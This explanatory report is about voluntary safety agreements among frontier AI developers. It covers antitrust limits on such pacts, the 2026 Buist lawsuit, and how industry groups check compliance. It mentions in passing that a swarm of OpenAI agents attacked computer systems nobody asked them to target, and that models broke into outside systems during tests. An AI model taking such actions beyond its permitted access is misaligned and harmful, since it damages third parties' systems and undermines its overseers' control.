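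It is unclear whether the companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants from these companies among the contributors but does not mention signatures. It also says the principles are meant to offer values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

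The difference between a principle, a pledge and a practice is easiest to see by asking what would count as breaking it.

| Kind | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Dumfries House: AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" | Nothing that everyone would agree on |
| Pledge | Paris Call: developers will have ways to shut down their models | Having no such mechanism, but outsiders could not tell |
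| Practice | Seoul: each company will publish a safety framework before the next summit | Having no published framework on that date |

Principles are still useful because companies that disagree about tests may still agree on values, and critics can later quote what a company publicly endorsed. In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice, including through clear accountability, testing and monitoring. But a company can endorse a principle without changing what it does. In the four-firm example, that would leave all four firms paying 80.

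### Rewriting a pledge from the Paris Call

In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models. Several phrases weaken the promise, and a group could replace each of them.

| Wording in the Paris Call | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | The developer decides which models qualify | Every model with a new name or version number |
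| "support the evaluation" | A short briefing might count | Ten working days of access before release |
| "qualified independent evaluators" | The Call does not define independence | An organisation that no member owns or controls |
| "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | A developer with no arrangements need not make any | Deleted |
| No evidence required | Outsiders cannot check | A published summary on the day of release |

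The practice would then read:

*Before releasing any general-purpose AI model under a new name or version number, each member gives at least one outside evaluator ten working days to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. No member may own or control the evaluator. On the day of release, the member publishes the evaluator's name, the dates of access and a summary of the results that the evaluator has approved.*

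Anyone could check most of this on the member's website on the day of release. In the survey example, three of the four firms already allow ten days or more, so only one would have to change.

The new version covers less than the original pledge because it names only two dangers, while the pledge applies to any, and leaves out models that a company uses only internally. A member could also avoid the test by updating a model without changing its version number, or could choose a lenient evaluator. The group could close the first loophole by including any update that raises a model's score on a named test by more than a set amount. It could close the second by keeping a list of approved evaluators, but it would need a fair way to choose them.

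The practice also allows a member to release a model that did badly, as long as it publishes the results. Some members may accept the practice for that reason. Customers could at least use the results to decide whether to buy the model, and regulators could ask the company to explain them.

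## How to keep a safety agreement within competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals, even when their purpose is safety. Rivals can usually share warnings and agree on tests if they design the arrangement carefully. An agreement to slow development is much riskier legally. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, alleging that they had made such an agreement.

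### Why safety agreements carry legal risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not break it, but may do so if it agrees on the delay with a rival. Even a public or unwritten agreement can count.

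Companies can also behave alike without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that the customers had to allege facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar behaviour. This defence is little use to a consortium that has published a minimum safety practice with its members' names on it, because the document itself suggests an agreement.

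Safety practices can restrict competition. Testing may delay a product or raise its price, and a rule about which products are acceptable can keep cheaper ones off the market.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases. So can private parties, who can claim three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had reduced the value of five million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year. The loss would be $60 million, and the award would be $180 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies involved in the slowdown, and that company would have no right to make the others pay a share.

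The risk of a lawsuit can deter companies from making a safety agreement even if they would probably win. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, including suits by states that need not follow federal policy. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, favours clearer protection for safety work.

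### Agreements condemned outright and agreements weighed

US courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two developers who agree not to offer their safest models below a certain price. Even if they did this to pay for safety research, a court could treat it as price fixing.

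Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The analysis usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition.
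3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Suppose a group requires ten working days of outside testing before each release. A plaintiff might show that this delayed releases by two weeks. The members could reply that the published results help buyers compare models, and the plaintiff could answer that five days would have been enough. The group will be better able to defend the requirement if it recorded its reasons for choosing ten days.

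A court may apply the rule of reason even to a limit on output if the product could not exist without some agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did so for college football because teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which set the rules, still lost because its limits on televised games restricted output without a good enough justification. AI developers would find it hard to rely on this case because each can release a model without the others' cooperation.

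### Four cases about standards and safety

Four leading Supreme Court cases on trade and professional associations each involved a different mistake that an AI safety group could repeat. Three concerned standards for physical products, and the fourth concerned a professional code of ethics.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner applied twice for the American Gas Association's seal of approval and failed both times. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the association's tests were not objective, and that competing manufacturers influenced them. It also alleged that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court held that the company had stated a valid claim. It treated the refusal to supply gas as a group boycott,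 which was illegal per se. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The Court has since narrowed this rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. A plaintiff seeking per se treatment in such a case must show that the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete. Large AI developers that also sell cloud computing might meet this condition.

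In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for a restriction on price competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

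This ruling affects how a group can justify its practice. A group that says "Buyers cannot judge these models without test results, so we will publish them" is describing a benefit to competition. One that says "If we compete freely, we will all release dangerous models" is closer to making the argument that the engineers lost, even if the claim is true. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people who never bought the product, but no court has decided this.

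*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a letter about the society's widely used safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had started to win customers from the dominant manufacturer. An executive of that manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the relevant part of the code. He planned a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's with colleagues and the subcommittee's chairman. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which suggested that such devices did not meet the code. The society sent the reply on its letterhead, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed it to customers.

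The Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers believed the volunteers because they appeared to speak for the society. An AI group runs the same risk if it lets one member's employee decide whether a rival's test complies. It could instead require two people from unaffected organisations to approve each interpretation, and it could publish the question and the answer.

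The last case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), was about a vote on an electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association published and many governments turned into law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and asked the association to approve it for use in buildings. An expert panel agreed, but the members still had to vote at an annual meeting. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390.

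Companies that jointly lobby a government are generally immune from antitrust claims, even if the law they want would hurt a rival. Allied Tube claimed this immunity because governments used the code. The Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake. Technically following the association's rules did not protect the steel companies. A consortium can reduce the risk of a similar case by giving each company one vote and making new members wait before they can vote.

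Under this immunity, AI developers can jointly ask Congress to require a test or a pause, as long as the request is genuine. If Congress does nothing, they cannot assume it is legal to carry out the same pause by agreement.

### What the 2004 Act protects

In the United States, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge standards bodies' development of standards under the rule of reason. If a body has also notified the Justice Department and the FTC of its activities in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. In the earlier subscription example, this limit would reduce the award from $180 million to $60 million.

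The Act covers only organisations that write voluntary consensus standards through procedures with openness, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A consortium whose board consists entirely of large developers would struggle to show a balance of interests. The Act does not protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales beyond what the standard reasonably requires.

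The Act's most important gap is that its definition of a standards development organisation excludes the parties that take part in one, so a member can still face triple damages for its own conduct when the organisation does not. In *Allied Tube*, for example, the defendant was the steel company, which the Act would not have protected.

Members can get similar protection from the older law that the 2004 Act amended, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures and limits damages if the participants notify the government. It could protect developers who build a test for biological risks together, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, so it would not cover a joint slowdown.

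### Asking the Justice Department first

A group that is unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The process has four steps:

1. Before starting, the group describes the plan in writing and supplies the relevant documents.
2. Officials examine it. They may ask for more information and talk to customers and competitors.
3. The department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or declines to give a view.
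4. It publishes the request and its reply. The group can ask to keep sensitive documents confidential.

A favourable letter offers limited reassurance because it covers only the plan the group described, and the department can still sue if the plan turns out to harm competition. It does not bind the FTC, the states, foreign authorities or private plaintiffs. The review can take several months, although in 2020 the department promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days.

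The process has worked for an agreement that resembles AI safety work. In October 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks. Technical information about attacks is unlikely to help companies coordinate their prices.

The Justice Department and the FTC have had no general guidelines on collaborations between competitors since 2024, when they withdrew the ones they had published in 2000. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the agencies restore and update those guidelines and confirm that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance. According to Felstead, by June 2026 several respondents had asked them to protect safety work between AI developers.

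### The European Union's conditions

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors include a chapter on standards. An agreement on a standard will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

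- Anyone affected can take part in writing the standard.
- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Anyone can obtain access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The third condition is hard to meet for a minimum safety practice, because every member agrees to follow the practice. A group could meet the condition by publishing the practice as a recommendation, but that would not solve the problem in the earlier four-firm example.

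A binding practice can still be lawful. The group must assess whether the practice actually restricts competition, considering the members' market share and how free they are to do more than it requires. If it does, Article 101 allows an exception when the agreement has real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

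The guidelines also have a newer chapter on sustainability agreements, which is more lenient toward standards that participants promise to follow. Its definition of sustainability is broad and includes human rights but does not mention AI safety, so a group should ask the Commission for informal guidance before relying on the chapter.

### Four agreements from safest to riskiest

The following ranking assumes that the members are leading AI developers with a large share of the market. A poorly designed agreement of one type could still carry more legal risk than a carefully designed agreement of the next, riskier type.

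| Agreement | Likely US treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, with low risk | Technical warnings have little to do with prices or plans |
| A common test before release | Rule of reason, with moderate risk | Buyers gain information, but releases may be delayed |
| Refusing to deal with firms that don't comply | Rule of reason or illegal per se | The group may exclude a competitor |
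| A joint slowdown | Possibly illegal per se | Rivals agree to limit what they produce |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share threat information. The main danger is that a warning will also reveal a company's commercial plans. An engineer can tell a rival that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards, but should leave out that the company plans to release the model in March at a lower price. A neutral secretariat can remove such details before passing the warning on.

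A common test needs more care. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing models before release would give more useful results, but it might reveal a company's plans to its rivals, so an outside evaluator should do it. Each member should also stay free to choose its release date, run harder tests and decide how to respond to the results. The ten-day practice proposed earlier leaves these decisions to each member. A rule against releasing models that score above a set limit is riskier because it restricts output directly.

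The third agreement would punish firms that skip the test. For instance, members might agree not to sell them computing power, as the utilities in *Radiant Burners* allegedly refused to supply gas. This penalty would be effective, but it could destroy a competitor whose model is safe. The group can instead publish the names of firms that meet the practice and let each customer or insurer decide independently how to respond. It should also offer newcomers fair terms of entry.

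A joint slowdown comes last because an agreement to stop developing or releasing products looks like a limit on output. The competition law risk depends on the agreement's design, as Felstead's 2025 paper shows. The paper examines a proposal by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the proposal.

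| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | None, since they are obeying the law |
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts separately with one auditor, which tells all of them to pause if any model fails | High, but an independent auditor and objective tests may support the rule of reason |
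| Pausing agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | Highest |

Felstead also notes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are the ones that would prove an agreement existed. Every kind of minimum safety practice has this problem, but it matters less for a common test, because under the rule of reason the members can at least explain the test's benefits.

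### The call to pace the frontier

The legal question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

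Amodei did not propose a complete halt. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which raises little antitrust concern. The second step combines two agreements with very different legal risks. Common safety standards resemble the test in the ranking above, while limits on the rate of progress resemble the joint slowdown. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he thought certain safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver.

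Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Not waiting is reasonable for sharing warnings or developing tests, which existing law often allows, but it would be much harder to defend for an agreement on how fast to improve models.

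### The class action

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users from Florida and California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they accuse the four companies in its title of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

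The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. According to Stan, it includes no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. It also uses the discussion of a waiver against the companies, arguing that those that asked about legality knew they were coordinating.

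The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and under *Twombly*, acting alike is not enough to prove one. Executives may publicly support slower development without promising each other anything. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes contact between rivals, but the companies may have discussed only tests or security. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, the companies will face the per se rule and *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs would also need to show how much a subscriber lost, which is difficult because nobody knows how good the models would have been without the agreement.

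No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, but other groups can already learn from the case to settle the legal basis for an agreement before executives announce or endorse it. A business review letter, for instance, is available only for conduct that has not begun.

### The exemption in Congress

Congress had considered the issue before the lawsuit. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. Congress tends to attach unrelated measures to this bill because the bill has to pass every year.

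The attempt produced no law that the companies could rely on. According to the complaint in *Buist*, Congress had enacted no exemption, and there were no reports of one by early December.

In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The following month the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That report describes the request as a broad exemption, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. This matters because a waiver for discussing dangerous capabilities would threaten competition far less than one for setting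 a common pace of development.

### The critics' case

Critics outside government also doubted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Karpf accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf wrote that the industry should not design its own regulation and that outside monitoring works only when a government can enforce it. Karpf also cited Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

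The concern about market leaders is strong. If every developer slows down, the leading company keeps its lead and may spend less to keep it. Customers wait longer for better products, and the companies decide among themselves how much safety they get in return. But the danger may still be real even if the leader benefits commercially, and a leader that slowed down alone might be overtaken by a less careful rival. This is a reason for a public authority to set the limit, or at least to approve it and check how the companies use the time.

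### What antitrust experts recommended

Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a November survey opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked them whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose experts with a range of political views and published their answers without names. Their views fell into four groups:

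- Some thought existing law was sufficient. One of them preferred direct regulation of AI, and another suggested using a standards organisation.
- The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption, but that guidance would help. Several respondents mentioned business review letters, and one asked for prompt replies.
- One respondent wanted guidance because *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. Agencies can also change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.
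- At least one thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

The survey collected opinions, so it cannot predict how a court would rule. Guidance, the most popular answer, can clarify the agencies' intentions, but it does not stop consumers from suing, as they did in *Buist*.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that present law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His view is consistent with the ranking above, in which only the last two agreements are at serious risk of per se treatment.

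Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules on the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks on its own initiative. Both approaches avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law or acts alone has not made an agreement with its rivals. But Congress may take years to pass a law, and a company that slows down alone has no assurance that the others will follow.

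## How members are checked and what happens when they fall short

A minimum safety practice lasts only if someone is likely to notice a lapse and the lapse costs the firm more than it saved. In the four-firm example, that meant more than 10 a year. Industry groups can rarely impose a penalty that large themselves. An insurer and a regulator backed the US nuclear operators' group, and the companies that issue web certificates answer to browser makers. The chemical industry's early programme had no comparable backing and did not reduce its members' pollution.

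Frontier AI developers have made many promises that nobody routinely checks. Researchers looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their 2023 pledges to the White House and found it for about half of the items. Six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Four ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: the member states whether it complied | Misunderstandings, and failures the member is willing to admit | A member that skipped a test can claim it ran one |
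| Peer review: other members' staff inspect | Poor work that only a practitioner would recognise | Rivals may go easy on each other or learn trade secrets |
| Outside audit: an independent organisation examines records and interviews staff | Gaps between the written policy and daily work | The member usually pays the auditor and may limit its access |
| Public evidence: anyone can read the record | Missing or late publications | Readers cannot see what the member left out |

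Many groups start with self-reporting because it is cheap. They can strengthen it by requiring a named executive to sign each report, because a false public statement may break consumer protection or securities law.

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so they check a sample, and it matters who chooses it. If a member releases 12 models in a year and skips the required test for three of them, an auditor who picks four releases at random has about a 75% chance of finding at least one skipped test. An auditor who picks two has about a 45% chance. If the member picks the releases, it could leave out all three, and the chance would be zero.

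The methods also make up for each other's weaknesses. If members publish the date of each test and the evaluator's name, anyone can see that a test took place, while an auditor with access to the records can judge whether it was a good one.

### From a private letter to lost business

The mildest response to a failure is a private letter to the member's chief executive or board. Members are more likely to admit problems if the first consequence is this mild, but a firm that does not care what its rivals think can ignore the letter.

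Publishing a member's failure lets customers, insurers and regulators respond. Groups are often reluctant to publish because the member pays part of their budget and the bad news reflects on everyone in the group. A rule that sets the timing in advance makes publishing easier. For instance, the group could publish any failure that a member has not corrected within 30 days.

Expulsion protects the group's name but may not hurt the firm. In the four-firm example, a firm outside the agreement pays less than the members do, so expulsion penalises a firm only if it values membership. Losing business is a much stronger penalty. As the competition cases showed, members should not organise a boycott themselves, so customers and insurers have to decide independently whether to stop doing business with the firm.

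### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged public confidence in every nuclear plant, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States now belongs to it.

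INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, made up of INPO staff and engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and reading records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how chief executives learned each other's ratings at an annual meeting, which embarrassed those whose plants rated worst.

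Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums. Because it insures most of the industry, it has good reason to charge a careless operator more. Federal law gives operators another reason to watch each other, since they must all contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own liability cover.

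Even INPO's private pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for several years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

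Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time. The public has little chance to spot such lapses by INPO because the institute keeps its reports and ratings confidential.

Emergency shutdowns of US reactors became much rarer after INPO's founding, but the NRC tightened its oversight in the same period, so it is hard to separate their effects. INPO's approach would also be harder to use in AI. Most utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly and lost nothing by lending an engineer to a plant in another state. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model.

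### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main US trade association for chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and process safety, and reported their own progress. In the early years, the association did not require outside audits or publish each company's results, and it expelled no member for failing to comply.

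King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each facility had reported to the government by how harmful each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business.

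The firms that joined polluted more than others in their industry, and they then improved more slowly than the firms that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. However, the facilities reported their own emissions, and members differed from non-members in other ways that might explain part of the gap.

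Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study of the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

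One likely explanation is that firms have their own reasons to follow advice on preventing explosions, which destroy their plants, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, companies will need less checking on practices that protect their own property, such as guarding model weights against theft, than on tests for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

The association later required members to obtain outside certification and began to publish results for individual companies.

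### Browser makers and web certificates

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. One careless issuer can endanger users everywhere, because a criminal who obtains a false certificate can impersonate a site that never dealt with that issuer.

Issuers and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 to agree on rules for certificates. The Forum writes the rules but cannot force anyone to trust an issuer. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep their own list of trusted issuers and decide separately which ones to remove.

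Certificate issuers are unusually easy to check. They undergo yearly audits, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in public logs, which anyone can search for errors. An issuer that makes a mistake has to explain it in a public forum, where other issuers and independent researchers question the explanation.

In early 2024 observers found that Entrust, a large American issuer, had issued roughly 26,000 certificates that broke the rules. Entrust took longer to cancel them than the five days the rules allowed. On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default, citing several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The cut-off eventually fell on 11 November. Certificates issued before then kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to switch. Mozilla separately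 set a later cut-off, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor the following year.

Removal from a major browser can end a certificate issuer's business, so the penalty easily exceeds what the issuer would save by breaking a rule. This also gives a few browser makers great power over the issuers. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper independent of the developers. Cloud platforms come closest because most customers reach AI models through them, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest platforms, also build models.

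### How AI companies scored on earlier pledges

Two studies have scored AI companies in detail. They measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| | 2023 White House commitments | Safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria |
| Benchmark | The wording of the commitments | Risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
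| Evidence | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | The frameworks themselves |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Median | 50% | 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13.3% | Cohere, 8% |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke eight broad pledges into 30 questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues. The companies' average score was 53.3%.

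The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%.) They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with 92.2%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images.

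A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept the pledge. The company may have kept it without publishing anything, and security teams in particular have good reason not to publish. But outsiders had only public evidence to go on, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as fulfilment and require a public report, for example after six months. Companies could also use the report to explain what they changed because of the pledge. The scores don't measure this, since a company gets full marks for something it was already doing.

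The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum gives companies a channel for sharing information, which was one of the pledges. But its members are also the largest developers, with more staff to write policies and more public attention, so the gap is weak evidence that the Forum changed their behaviour.

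Publishing a safety framework is the clearest test of whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments, and all the signatories had promised to do so by February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published one in November 2025. The omissions were public, but the commitments set no penalty for them.

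The frameworks that did appear are hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that phrases such as "may consider" often leave major decisions, including whether to pause development, up to the company. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The study graded only the documents, so its grades may not match how the companies behave.

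A company that adopted every best practice found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where copying is probably easiest. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, although banks and manufacturers have used it for decades. An industry group could raise minimum safety practices considerably by requiring what at least one member already does.

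### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) It followed several incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

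1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

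The layers are meant to catch each other's failures. An internal team, for instance, knows the systems well, but executives can overrule it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have intervened if its members had been willing to challenge the executives.

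The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Due | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
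| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for putting technical safety controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

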